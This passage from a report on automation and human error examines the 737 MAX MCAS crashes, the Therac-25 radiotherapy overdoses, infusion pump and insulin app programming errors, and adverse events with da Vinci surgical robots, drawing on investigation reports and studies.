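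After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS trimmed nose-down for 10 seconds. The crew trimmed back, and the cycle repeated several more times before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain stopped it with the cutout switches. He then switched the trim back on, but the problem returned almost at once, so he cut the trim out again. The crew flew the rest of the way using manual trim and landed safely.

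The captain told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light for the system that provides control feel. But the crew did not record the stick shaker or their use of the runaway stabilizer procedure in the aircraft's log, so the next crew did not know what had worked. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) reports that Indonesian investigators listed this omission among nine contributing factors.

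Lion Air 610 took off from Jakarta the following morning with the same 20-degree difference between its angle-of-attack readings, and the crew again faced continuous warnings. The first officer asked a controller for the aircraft's altitude and later its speed. Once the flaps were up, MCAS trimmed nose-down for 10 seconds. The crew corrected the trim, and about five seconds later MCAS trimmed nose-down again. The crew then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS from operating. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each input with electric trim but did not fully reverse the last few. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

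On 10 March 2019, shortly after Ethiopian Airlines 302 took off from Addis Ababa, the reading from its left angle-of-attack sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees above the right one. The stick shaker started. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS trimmed the nose down for nine seconds, and the captain only partly corrected this. Five seconds later, MCAS began trimming the nose down again. The captain fully reversed this second input, but some of the first remained. The crew then discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them.

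This stopped MCAS but left the aircraft out of trim, so the pilots had to keep pulling to stay level. According to the Ethiopian preliminary report, the first officer tried to trim by hand and said it was not working. About 32 seconds before the crash, the recorder registered two short nose-up electric inputs, which suggests the crew had turned the electric trim back on. Five seconds later, MCAS trimmed nose-down again and the aircraft began its final dive. All 157 people on board died.

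### What the crews knew

Neither Lion Air crew had been told about MCAS. PBS's *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds* reports that, according to the head of Indonesia's investigation, neither the flight manual nor pilot training had included it. The earlier crew still noticed the trim moving and found a switch that stopped it, while the crew of flight 610 kept correcting the trim without stopping what was moving it.

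Before the Ethiopian flight, the FAA issued an emergency directive on 7 November 2018. In it, the FAA described how a bad sensor could cause repeated nose-down trim, and instructed pilots to set the trim switches to cutout and leave them there for the rest of the flight. The FAA added in a note that pilots could first use electric trim to relieve the force on the column. The Ethiopian crew used the cutout switches while the aircraft still had too much nose-down trim. Manual trimming gets harder as speed increases, so the remaining trim was difficult to remove by hand.

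The FAA had inferred from the first Lion Air flight that an average crew with no prior knowledge of the problem could diagnose and handle it. One success was weak evidence for this, especially as the next crew to face the same fault had crashed. The first flight showed that recovery was possible, but not how often crews would manage it.

### How the authorities divided responsibility

Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee published 89 findings on Lion Air 610 but did not single out one cause (Bellamy, 2019). It judged MCAS's design and certification inadequate. It also found that the designers' assumptions about pilots followed industry guidelines but were wrong, according to Business Jet Traveler. The contributing factors it listed included poor crew coordination and maintenance. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes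 the committee's conclusion that the crew did not understand the sequence of events or know how to resolve it.

Ethiopian investigators put much more weight on the design. Their final report, released in December 2022, named MCAS's repeated nose-down inputs, caused by false sensor data, as the most probable cause. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was part of the cause, but argued that the crew could have recovered by following the procedures available at the time. It wanted the finding to include the crew's inadequate use of electric trim and management of thrust. France's BEA also thought the Ethiopian report gave too little attention to the crew. Its criticisms included their failure to carry out the procedures for a stall warning and unreliable airspeed before MCAS first activated.

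The NTSB and BEA were right that the crew had opportunities to recover. Trimming fully before using the cutout switches would have made the aircraft much easier to fly, and reducing thrust would have limited the speed, making the trim wheel easier to turn. But this argument is less persuasive as a defence of the design, because the NTSB had itself found in 2019 that the crews on the three flights responded differently from one another and from what Boeing had assumed when it rated unintended MCAS activation as a "major" hazard, two levels below "catastrophic". The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots.

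### The MCAS redesign

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019 and approved its return in November 2020. The agency added a requirement that safe flight after any foreseeable stabilizer failure must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure. Boeing made several changes to how MCAS behaves.

| Original design | Redesign | Effect on the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor could activate MCAS | The computers compare both sensors and disable MCAS for the rest of the flight if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time | One false reading should not start a conflict |
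| Releasing the trim switch reset MCAS | MCAS can activate only once until the angle of attack falls again | The pilot's correction does not lead to another full input |
| Repeated inputs could add up without a suitable limit | A limit on total stabilizer movement disables MCAS if it is reached | The pilot can keep the aircraft level using the column alone |
| A computer fault could command unwanted trim | The two flight control computers check each other's trim commands and can block a faulty one | The pilot does not have to catch the fault in time |

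Both recorded disagreements, of about 20 and 59 degrees, were far above the new 5.5-degree threshold. The limit on total movement is a safeguard in case the sensor comparison does not prevent a false activation. MCAS now also accounts for the pilot's trim when it returns the stabilizer after a real high-angle manoeuvre.

Airbus had resolved its conflict by letting a strong push or pull disconnect the autopilot. That would not have worked for MCAS, which is meant to operate while the pilot is pulling. Boeing instead limited MCAS's authority so that the pilot would keep enough control even if it activated by mistake.

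Boeing also corrected an alert that tells pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagree. Boeing had intended the alert to be standard, but it worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack gauge. The steps that pilots must memorise in the revised runaway stabilizer procedure include using electric trim to reduce the force on the column.

The FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020) reports that an independent panel found the redesign safe and compliant but left some work for after the aircraft's return. The panel wanted Boeing to give the airspeed disagreement alert a suitable priority, so that pilots could decide what to deal with first when several alerts appeared at once. It also asked the FAA to consider whether pilots of all large airliners, not just 737s, needed special training in how their trim systems work.

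## Programming errors in radiotherapy machines and infusion pumps

Unlike the 737 MAX pilots, who could feel the aircraft pulling against them, a nurse programming an infusion pump or an operator entering a radiotherapy prescription feels no resistance when something is wrong. The machine accepts the entry and starts. For a while the treatment may look the same whether the dose is right or a hundred times too high, and the operator's only evidence is often what the screen shows.

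Sometimes the operator enters the wrong number and the device delivers it, and sometimes the device registers a different number from the one the operator correctly entered. Rereading the screen can expose the first kind of error, but it can expose the second only if the screen shows what the machine has registered, which the Therac-25's did not.

### The Therac-25 overdoses

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) installed eleven Therac-25 radiotherapy machines in the United States and Canada. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) documents six massive overdoses involving these machines between June 1985 and January 1987. Leveson and Turner worked from lawsuits and regulators' files, and had to infer much of their account of how AECL developed the software.

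The machine treated shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam at a target, and a filter then absorbed much of the output. This beam was about 100 times stronger than the one used for electron treatment. In electron mode, magnets spread the weaker beam over the treatment area. A turntable rotated the right equipment into the beam's path. The main hazard was that the stronger beam could fire with no target or filter in the way.

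On 21 March 1986, an experienced operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray out of habit, then noticed that the patient needed electrons. She moved the cursor up, changed the entry to "e" and pressed the return key several times to keep the other settings. The screen showed that the settings were verified and the beam was ready. When she turned it on, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a dose of 6 units, although she had requested 202. She pressed "P" for "proceed", and the same thing happened.

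The patient had been prescribed 180 rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation dose). He had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up when the operator pressed "P". She could not see or hear him because the video monitor was off and the audio monitor did not work. Later simulations indicated that he had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second. He died five months after the overdose.

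AECL's engineers could not reproduce the malfunction, and the clinic put the machine back into use on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died within three weeks.

### Why the speed of typing mattered

After the second overdose, the clinic's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator to repeat what she had done. They found that the malfunction appeared only when they edited the prescription quickly. AECL's engineers could not reproduce it until Hager told them how fast to type.

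The Therac-25's software ran several tasks at once. One task read the mode and energy the operator had entered, looked up the beam settings and adjusted a set of magnets, which took about 8 seconds. It was supposed to check for edits during that time, but a programming error made it stop checking after the first part. A separate task positioned the turntable according to the latest entry. If the operator changed "x" (X-ray) to "e" (electron) and returned to the bottom of the screen within those 8 seconds, the turntable could move to the electron position while the beam kept its X-ray settings. Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on the timing of the tasks.

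The operator was wrong about the machine's mode because her screen showed the electron mode she had requested, not the combination of settings the machine was using. Reading the screen more carefully would not have revealed the mismatch. The Asiana 214 pilots were also wrong about their automation's mode, but their displays showed HOLD and they missed it.

The Therac-25 operator's experience made the accident more likely, because a slow typist would not have triggered the fault. The manufacturer, AECL, had also made entry faster. Operators had complained that typing in a treatment plan took too long, so before installing the first machine the company let them copy existing values with the return key.

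### Why the fault injured people

The Therac-20, an older machine with the same software error, provides the best evidence that the error did not have to hurt anyone. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger noticed that fuses blew and breakers tripped as often as three times a week when new students started using the machine. He traced this to the odd ways they edited the settings. The Therac-20 had independent circuits that kept the beam off if its scanning equipment was not working properly, so the error blew fuses rather than harming patients. AECL had relied on software for much of this protection in the Therac-25, where the error killed patients.

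The Therac-25 would still have been unsafe with that fault corrected. In January 1987, a different error gave a patient in Yakima, Washington, an estimated 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. The software skipped a check of the turntable's position whenever a counter rolled over to zero, once in every 256 passes. The operator happened to give the "set" command at that moment, and the beam came on with the turntable in a position meant only for aiming a light at the patient.

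The machine's error reporting also encouraged operators to continue. A sheet attached to the Tyler machine explained Malfunction 54 as "dose input 2". An AECL technician later testified that this meant the dose had been either too high or too low. The display suggested it was too low, because the beam had overwhelmed the sensors that measured the dose. The machine also classed the problem as minor, so it triggered only a "pause" that the operator could clear with one key.

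Operators had learned that such pauses were harmless. They normally responded by pressing "P", and until then the only consequence had been inconvenience. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. One operator involved in an overdose testified that her instructors had described so many safety mechanisms that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

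Canadian regulators had seen this danger before the Tyler accidents. In Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, an operator repeatedly pressed "P" while the display showed "no dose", and the patient received an estimated 13,000 to 17,000 rads. That November, the regulators asked AECL for changes that included making the machine suspend treatment and require a reset after a dose-rate malfunction. AECL instead reduced the number of permitted retries from five to three.

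Leveson and Turner called the user interface "really a side issue" in the accidents, and they were right about the first exposure at Tyler. The machine shut off the beam about 0.3 seconds after it started, but the beam had already done serious damage, so no message could have prevented the injury. But a clear warning of a possible overdose would have given the operator a reason not to press "P", and the clinic a reason not to treat the second patient.

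AECL first wrote to clinics telling them to remove the up-arrow key and disable its contacts. The FDA objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the hazard. The final changes, which the FDA approved in 1987, added hardware to stop the beam after a single excessive pulse, as well as an independent check of the turntable. Every fault in the dose measurement now suspended treatment, and readable messages replaced the numbered codes.

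### A four-day dose in four hours

In a Canadian chemotherapy accident in 2006, the pump delivered exactly what the nurse had entered, whereas in the Therac-25 accidents at Tyler the operator's final entry was correct. *Fluorouracil Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2007), by the Institute for Safe Medication Practices Canada (ISMP Canada), an independent non-profit organisation, reconstructs the Canadian case. According to *Important Findings from an In-depth Analysis of a Medication Incident*, the Alberta Cancer Board released the analysis so that others could learn from it.

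A 43-year-old woman was due to receive 5,250 mg of fluorouracil over four days from a portable pump. The solution contained 45.57 mg per millilitre, and the pump needed a rate in millilitres per hour. The calculation has three steps:

- 5,250 mg ÷ 4 days = 1,312.5 mg per day
- 1,312.5 mg per day ÷ 45.57 mg/mL = 28.8 mL per day
- 28.8 mL per day ÷ 24 hours = 1.2 mL per hour

The nurse left out the last step and entered 28.8. The pump ran 24 times too fast and emptied the bag in about four hours. The patient noticed the pump beeping that evening and returned to the clinic, but there was no antidote. She died 22 days after the infusion.

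The nurse had checked her result, 28.8 mL per hour, against the pharmacy's label. The label gave the rate per 24 hours first, as 28.8 mL, and the correct hourly rate after it in brackets, so the check seemed to confirm her mistake. She was new to the unit and had never given a four-day fluorouracil infusion, and 28.8 mL per hour was an ordinary rate for other drugs there.

A second nurse checked the programming on the way to another task. Unable to find a calculator, this nurse did the sum mentally and on paper, and confirmed the rate. ISMP Canada concluded that the check was not truly independent. Neither nurse roughly estimated how long the bag would last, which would have exposed the error. At about 30 mL per hour, a bag of about 130 mL lasts a little over four hours.

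The pump did not show how long the infusion would take, and it had no limit to block an excessive dose. Its menu was also confusing. The option for millilitres per hour read only "mL", and "container size" meant the total volume to deliver.

### What happened when other nurses tried the pump

The investigators asked nurses at an Ontario clinic to program the same pump model from a copy of the label. Six nurses completed five trials, because one had to leave and another finished for her. Three of the five trials produced an incorrect entry.

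One nurse entered 28.8 mL per hour and did not notice the error. She confirmed the rate when a tester playing the second nurse asked her to. Another tester asked whether it made sense for about 130 mL over four days, and she said yes. She was shaken when she learned the correct rate.

The other two nurses confused millilitres with milligrams. One typed 28.8 as milligrams per hour but quickly corrected it. The other tried to enter 1.2 milligrams per hour, and the pump rejected it because the minimum was 5. A similar error probably occurred on Air Inter 148, where the crew seems to have entered the right digits while the autopilot was using different units.

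The nurses had not used this model before, so the trials overstate how often experienced users would make programming errors. But the nurse who repeated the fatal error worked in a home chemotherapy programme and made it under much calmer conditions, which is strong evidence that the error did not depend on an unusually careless nurse.

The investigators also found eight similar cases, seven of them fatal. In the case where the patient survived, a nurse had programmed 48 mL per hour instead of 2, again a 24-fold error that suggests someone entered a daily rate as an hourly one. That patient had received only a third of the planned dose of cisplatin, a second chemotherapy drug that adds to the toxicity. Safety organisations received at least three more reports of accidental fluorouracil overdoses in 2015.

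After the death, the clinic removed the 24-hour rate from its labels and added a brightly coloured label with the figures for the pump. It also kept patients for an hour so that a nurse could make a third check. About three months after the accident, an investigator watched two nurses set up and check a pump. Neither seemed to read the coloured label, and both took the rate from the old white one. Removing the misleading number was therefore probably more useful than adding the correct one on a second label.

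### Painkiller pumps and the wrong concentration

A patient-controlled painkiller pump gives a small dose when the patient presses a button, with a minimum wait between doses and a limit on the total. The nurse enters the dose in milligrams, but the pump delivers a volume, so it also needs the drug's concentration to calculate that volume. If the concentration figure is wrong, every dose is wrong by the same factor, and so is the total on the display.

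In 2003, Vicente and colleagues described the death of a healthy 19-year-old woman after a caesarean section. Her doctor had ordered 2 mg of morphine per dose. The usual cassette, with 1 mg per mL, was unavailable, so a nurse loaded one with 5 mg per mL. The pump was apparently still set to 1 mg per mL, so it would have delivered 2 mL for each dose, which contained 10 mg of morphine.

A second nurse confirmed that the dose, waiting time and four-hour limit matched the order. She did not check the concentration setting, and she had no key to open the pump and read the cassette. Later, a nurse found the patient snoring and could not wake her. The pump displayed a total of 20 mg, but the patient had probably received about 100 mg. The four-hour limit of 30 mg did not protect her because, at the wrong concentration setting, it allowed 150 mg.

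The programming error is an inference, because the hospital did not take the pump out of service and its record of the infusion was therefore unavailable. The main evidence is that the volume missing from the cassette fits a fivefold error. The solution left in the cassette measured 3.8 mg per millilitre instead of 5, and Vicente and colleagues did not rule out tampering.

They then estimated how many people such errors had killed. They searched the FDA's database and other sources for deaths involving the same pump, and found between five and eight. The range reflects anonymous reports that might have duplicated others. Earlier studies suggested that reporting systems captured only 1.2% to 7.7% of adverse events, so they divided by those rates:

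- Low estimate: 5 ÷ 0.077 = about 65 deaths
- High estimate: 8 ÷ 0.012 = about 667 deaths

The manufacturer said that 22 million patients had used the pump since 1988. Based on that figure, the risk is between 1 in 338,800 and 1 in 33,000.

Most of this tenfold range comes from the assumed reporting rates, which describe adverse events in general and may not apply to deaths. Hospitals may be more likely to report a death than a minor overdose, in which case the estimates are too high. But the reports came mainly from the United States, while the pump was used in many countries, which would make the estimates too low. The figures support the claim that a rare error can kill dozens of people when millions use the device, but they are too uncertain for comparing this pump with others.

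*Programming errors from patient-controlled analgesia* (Lederer, Benzer and colleagues, 2003) is an exchange of letters debating the case. One correspondent thought the main lesson was the nurse's response to a patient who was snoring loudly and would not wake. Another objected that the article by Vicente and colleagues made one pump seem uniquely dangerous. They replied that the circumstances of the death had determined which model they studied. Responding to a letter about stress and fatigue, they argued that designers should expect users to be tired and distracted.

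The first correspondent had a point, because a faster response might have saved the patient whatever had caused the overdose. A faster response is worth having as a second defence, but it doesn't justify leaving the pump as it was. The nurse who programmed it had done so at least 50 times a year since 1996 without problems, so lack of practice is a poor explanation. In an earlier dispute over the same pump, a contributor to APSF (2000), the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, argued that training cannot fully compensate for poor design.

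Most reported errors with patient-controlled analgesia pumps do no harm. AHRQ PSNet's *Medication errors involving patient-controlled analgesia* (2010) summarises a study of nearly 10,000 error reports from US hospitals, in which 6.5% of the errors harmed a patient. The most common errors involved the wrong dose or quantity.

### The FDA's review of infusion pumps

The FDA received about 56,000 adverse event reports involving infusion pumps from 2005 to 2009, and manufacturers carried out 87 recalls. Those reports included more than 500 deaths, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *FDA Launches Initiative to Reduce Infusion Pump Risks* (2010). In its white paper *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* (2010), the FDA concluded that many of the problems, including some that looked like user error, came from the pumps' design and engineering.

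Faults in an infusion pump can be hard to distinguish from errors by the nurse. On one pump, a fault called "key bounce" occasionally registered a single press as two, so that one zero became two. Another design did not make clear whether the nurse should enter a patient's weight in pounds or kilograms. In both cases the pump might later show a wrong entry, and an investigator who saw only that entry could easily blame the nurse.

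The FDA did not break down the 56,000 reports by kind of problem. Fourteen of the recalls were in the most serious class, meaning that using the device had a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. The FDA responded by asking manufacturers for more design information and for tests in the settings where people would use the pumps. It also offered to analyse the pumps' software before its formal review.

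### Missing decimal points in insulin delivery

Automated insulin delivery systems adjust a pump using readings from a glucose sensor. The user still requests extra insulin for meals, often by typing in a number. The user is usually the patient or a parent, with no second person to check the dose.

In 2023, Insulet found a fault in the Android app for its Omnipod 5 system. If a user typed a dose without a zero before the decimal point, the app ignored the point. According to the FDA's *Insulet Corporation Recalls Omnipod 5 Android App due to a Software Error*, an entry of ".2" became 2 units and ".20" could become 20 units, 100 times the intended dose. Too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar. The recall covered 28,919 devices, and there were two reported injuries and no reported deaths.

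Unlike the Therac-25, the app displayed the dose it had registered and required the user to confirm it, so a careful user could catch the error. But the confirmation screen was the last defence, and people who have just typed a number have little reason to expect a different one. The small number of reported injuries may mean that most users noticed the error, or that few typed doses this way.

Similar problems appeared in the Omnipod 5 iPhone app. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Omnipod 5 Automated Insulin Delivery System* (2025) describes a fault that Insulet reported to users in May 2025. On phones set to a regional format with a decimal comma, the app did not recognise the comma, so 0.1 units could become 1 unit. In September, Insulet began another recall, covering 174,013 units. According to a second FDA notice with the same title (2025), holding a finger on an entry field to magnify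 it while pressing a number could enter that digit twice.

The FDA attributed both 2025 faults to software design. They arose from ordinary phone features, the regional settings and the magnifier, which a manufacturer does not control the way it controls its own pump's keypad. Testing the app with typical entries would miss these faults. Analysts can use formal models of an interface to search unusual sequences more thoroughly, but only if the models include the relevant phone features.

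### Can dose limits catch these errors?

The main remedy for programming errors is the drug library, a list of dose limits stored in many newer pumps. It works only if the nurse selects the drug from the list. The nurse can override the alert from a soft limit, but a hard limit blocks the entry.

A pump's drug library works best against large errors in the dose itself. It is much less effective when the pump's information about the drug is wrong, or when the incorrect dose would be normal for another patient.

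| Error | Would a dose limit catch it? |
|---|---|
| Fluorouracil at 28.8 mL per hour instead of 1.2 | Yes, if the nurse selected the drug and the library had a suitable limit. A general limit on flow would not, because 28.8 was normal for other drugs |
| Morphine programmed at a fifth of its real concentration | Probably not. The pump would calculate a dose of 2 mg, which was what the doctor had ordered |
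| Insulin dose of 2 units instead of 0.2 | Only if the user never needs as much as 2 units |
| Insulin dose of 20 units instead of 0.20 | Probably, if the limit reflects that user's normal doses |
| Therac-25 overdose at Tyler | No. The prescription on the screen was normal |

Even where a soft limit would detect the error, its effect depends on how the nurse responds to the alert. The nurse in the Canadian trials who twice defended 28.8 mL per hour might well have overridden an alert too, because the label seemed to confirm her figure and she thought she was right. Therac-25 operators became used to continuing past warnings because they were frequent and usually harmless.

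Hospitals can count how often nurses override alerts, but the override rate alone is a poor measure of safety. In a hypothetical example, a pump's drug library produces 1,000 alerts, 50 for real errors and 950 for unusual but correct doses, and nurses override 950 of the 1,000. They may have stopped all 50 errors, or they may have let all 50 through and changed 50 correct doses. The override rate is 95% either way. To tell which happened, someone has to check whether each dose was appropriate and what the nurse did after the alert. Even then, the figures leave out infusions that nurses run without selecting a drug from the library.

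Hard limits avoid the problem of overrides. ISMP Canada recommended designing portable pumps so that an excessive rate is impossible to enter, and compared this safeguard to cars that will not shift out of park unless the driver is pressing the brake. A hard limit suits fluorouracil because no one intends to give a 24-fold overdose. It is harder to apply to a drug whose correct dose varies widely between patients. If the limit is too tight, nurses will need a way around it in an emergency, and may start using that workaround routinely.

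A pump can also show what an entry will do. If the fluorouracil pump had displayed "bag empty at 7 pm today", this would have contradicted the nurse's instruction to the patient to come back in four days. She could have noticed the error without repeating the calculation or knowing the drug's normal rate. Such a display would not have helped with the morphine pump, which was calculating from the wrong concentration. The nurse needed to see how much liquid had left the cassette, and Vicente and colleagues recommended that nurses check and record this instead of relying on the display.

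## Surgical robots and software-guided instruments

A surgeon controls a surgical robot continuously, whereas a nurse programs an infusion pump and leaves it to run. The da Vinci, made by Intuitive and long the market leader, copies the surgeon's hand movements with small instruments inside the patient. The surgeon can see and correct each movement as it happens, so a mistake is less likely to go unnoticed for hours, as one did with the fluorouracil pump. However, the surgeon relies on the robot for almost all information about the instruments.

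### From the surgeon's hand to the instrument

The surgeon sits at a console away from the operating table, with fingers in two hand controls and feet near a set of pedals. An assistant stands beside the patient to insert and change the instruments. Control runs in a loop:

1. Sensors measure the movements of the surgeon's hands, wrists and fingers.
2. A computer scales the movements down. At a setting of 3:1, moving a hand 6 cm moves the instrument 2 cm. The computer also filters out small, rapid movements, which are more likely to be tremor than intention.
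3. Motors move the instrument, and sensors on each joint of the robot's arm check its position.
4. A camera inside the patient sends a magnified three-dimensional picture to the console, and the surgeon adjusts the next movement.

The pedals and switches change what the hand controls do. One pedal holds the instruments still and lets the surgeon steer the camera. Another, the clutch, disconnects the hand controls so the surgeon can bring both hands back to a comfortable position. The da Vinci can hold more than two instruments, so the surgeon has to switch a hand control from one robotic arm to another. Other pedals send electric current through an instrument to cut or seal tissue.

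These settings are modes, because the same movement of a hand or foot has different effects in each. A surgeon who has lost track of which arm is active may move an instrument outside the camera's view or send current through the wrong instrument.

### Where the loop breaks

The da Vinci models in use up to 2013 gave the surgeon no sense of touch. Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues (2015), in *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, linked this to reported accidental injuries to the aorta, heart and lungs. Surgeons had sometimes torn blood vessels because they could not feel how hard the instrument was gripping. The narrow camera view also makes it easy to lose track of the horizon or the instrument's position in the body. A surgeon at the console can't see the robot's arms moving around the patient.

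In other cases, the instrument did not follow the surgeon's hand. During a heart bypass operation reported in 2010, an instrument seemed stuck when the surgeon moved the hand control, then jumped forward and punctured an artery. In a 2012 report, one of the robot's arms jumped and its forceps cut an artery in the patient's chest. The team switched to open surgery, finishing the operation without the robot through a larger incision.

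The robot also stops if readings from the two sensors that measure a joint's angle differ by more than a set tolerance, a check similar to the A330's comparison of airspeed readings. Disagreements between joint sensors account for most of the error codes that Alemzadeh and colleagues list as the most common. The team can clear a recoverable error by resetting the system, but after a non-recoverable one they have to stop using the robot.

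A surgical robot can stop more safely than an aircraft because the patient is lying still and a team is standing by, but a cut artery will keep bleeding while the robot is stopped. To continue the operation by hand, the team must withdraw the instruments and move the robot's arms out of the way, and the surgeon must leave the console and scrub. This handover depends on several people working together, whereas a pilot can take the controls at once when the autopilot disconnects.

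### Fourteen years of FDA reports

The published version of the same study, by Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016), covers reports to the FDA from January 2000 to December 2013. Nancy Leveson, who also investigated the Therac-25 accidents, was a co-author. The researchers searched more than 2.9 million records for the names of robotic devices and their manufacturers, and removed duplicates. They then used software to extract details such as the type of surgery and the malfunction from the written descriptions, and reviewed the results by hand.

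The study found 10,624 reports, about 98% of them from manufacturers and distributors. The reports included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions, and the remaining 1,028 were classed as "other" or gave no type. Surgeons in the United States performed about 1.75 million robotic operations in the same period, so there was roughly one report for every 160 operations.

In 1,104 of the reports, or 10.4%, the team had to interrupt the operation. Teams restarted the system in 3.1% of all reports, converted to a non-robotic method in 7.3% and rescheduled in 2.5%, and some did more than one of these. The 1,104 interruptions would be about one per 1,600 robotic operations, but the true rate is probably higher because many events go unreported.

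The problems that stopped operations were mostly different from those that injured patients. System errors and loss of the camera picture made up only 7.4% of reports but 59% of conversions. Of the 536 reports of system errors, 23 involved an injury and one a death. The 1,111 reports of electrical arcing or damaged instrument covers included 193 injuries, such as burns, but only 18 conversions. Conversions are therefore a poor measure of harm. Converting may be the right decision, and Alemzadeh and colleagues did not treat it as an adverse event in itself.

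They also counted 1,078 reports of "unintended operation", involving 52 injuries and two deaths. Some of these were clear automation surprises, such as an instrument moving without a command. But the category also includes instruments that did not work or that the robot did not recognise, so the total doesn't show how often a robot moved unexpectedly.

### Device fault or surgeon's mistake?

Alemzadeh and colleagues reviewed the stated causes in 410 injury reports from before 2013. Device malfunctions accounted for 62% and mistakes by the surgeon or staff for 7%. By contrast, an earlier review by Manoucheri and colleagues of 50 injuries and deaths in gynaecological surgery, also reported to the FDA, attributed more to operator error (21%) than to technical failure (14%), and judged the rest not directly related to the robot.

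The two reviews covered different operations, but the gap is also a reason to treat the source with caution. Companies submit almost all the reports, and a surgeon's mistake is less likely to lead to a report than a faulty device is, so the 7% is probably too low.

Dividing the cases into device faults and human mistakes also hides those that involve both. In one case that Alemzadeh and colleagues examined closely, an electronic part failed and the robot stopped with a non-recoverable error. The surgeon operated the camera by hand instead of converting. The operation became very long, carbon dioxide that was holding the body cavity open escaped, and the patient was injured. The researchers also blamed poor training and troubleshooting procedures. This case could be counted as a device malfunction, but the failed part alone does not explain the injury.

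The researchers' list of flawed practices includes poor coordination of hand and foot movements, incorrect exchange of instruments, and lack of training with specific features of the system. A surgeon might confuse modes under these conditions. But the researchers did not count how often each occurred, and the short reports rarely describe what the surgeon believed.

### Newer figures

Hsieh and Huang (2025), in *Adverse events and device malfunctions in da Vinci robotic surgery*, analysed 66,651 FDA reports from January 2015 to June 2025. They estimated that surgeons performed 15.9 million da Vinci operations in that period. The table compares their rates with rates calculated from the earlier study's totals.

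| Reports per 100,000 operations | 2000 to 2013 | 2015 to mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | About 609 | 420.1 |
| Injuries | About 80 | 55.2 |
| Deaths | About 8 | 3.1 |
| Conversions | About 45 | 21.8 |
| Rescheduled or abandoned operations | About 15 | 2.1 |

Every rate fell, but this may not mean that the robots and their users improved, because the two studies calculated their rates from different totals. The earlier one used operations in the United States. The newer one must have used a worldwide total, because Intuitive's *20 Million Patients Benefit from da Vinci Surgery Globally* (2026) puts the number of patients worldwide at just over 20 million up to the end of 2025. If hospitals elsewhere are less likely to report to an American regulator, the rates would fall even if safety had not improved.

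Hsieh and Huang also compared models and found that the da Vinci SP, which operates through a single incision, had about 30 times the rate of reported injuries of the X and Xi models and about six times the rate of reported deaths. Gaps this large deserve investigation, but they could partly reflect surgeons using the SP for different operations, or closer reporting on a newer machine. Hsieh and Huang called for registries that would follow operations from the start.

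The robots' own records avoid some of these problems. According to UroToday's *Robotic surgery and patient safety* (2025), Marco Paciotti used Intuitive's data on 1.84 million operations with the X and Xi in 2022. The system produced an alert in 2.45% of them, or about 45,000. Teams abandoned 0.07% of the operations and converted 0.05% to another surgical method. The conversion rate, 50 per 100,000 operations, is more than twice the rate in the FDA reports, which suggests that those reports miss many conversions.

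*Reliability of the da Vinci robotic surgical system* (Paciotti, Fasulo and Lughezzani, 2025) pooled 25 studies covering 3.3 million operations and estimated that malfunctions occurred in 1.0% of operations, led to conversion in 0.09% and injured patients in 0.01%. These estimates are good evidence that the equipment seldom fails, but they provide little evidence about mode confusion, because a surgeon pressing the wrong pedal does not count as a malfunction if the robot responds correctly.

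### A first operation in Newcastle

An inquest can examine training and teamwork more closely than a device report. In early 2015, Stephen Pettitt, aged 69, had the United Kingdom's first robotic mitral valve repair at the Freeman Hospital in Newcastle. The mitral valve controls blood flow between two chambers of the heart. The team had to finish the operation by conventional open-heart surgery, and he died days later of multiple organ failure.

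It was also the lead surgeon's first robotic mitral valve repair. He had practised with the equipment unsupervised and had watched only four such operations, according to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Robotic surgery and the coroner*. BBC's *Robot surgery experts 'left theatre before end of heart operation'* reports that the inquest heard he had declined training on the robot and had later told a colleague he "could have done some more dry-run training".

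The hospital had arranged for proctors, experts who advise a team during a new procedure. They left partway through the operation without telling the staff, according to Eastern Eye's *Heart surgeon turned down training on pioneering robot*. The operation damaged the wall between the heart's upper chambers.

The coroner, Karen Dilks, concluded that Pettitt died from complications of the operation and "in part, because the operation was undertaken with robotic assistance". She said the hospital trust should have a policy on the use of proctors, and warned of a risk of further deaths (BBC, *Newcastle robot surgery inquest*). In January 2019 she sent a report to the Royal College of Surgeons of England (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *Stephen Pettitt*, 2019).

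The accounts of the inquest do not describe a fault in the robot, so a more reliable machine would probably not have helped. The team needed a surgeon with more practice and an agreed rule about when the proctors could leave. The proctors were a safeguard against the surgeon's inexperience, but the staff did not know when the proctors had left. Similarly, the Miami crew did not know that their autopilot had disengaged.

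### When the screen shows the instrument in the wrong place

Some surgical software only shows the surgeon where an instrument is. A navigation system matches the patient's head to a scan taken before the operation, tracks the instrument, and marks the position of its tip on the scan. This is useful in sinus surgery, where the surgeon works close to the brain, the eyes and the carotid arteries, which carry blood to the brain. But if the match or the tracking is off by a few millimetres, the marker is in the wrong place and looks just as precise. The Therac-25 operator had a similar problem, because the screen showed settings the machine was not using.

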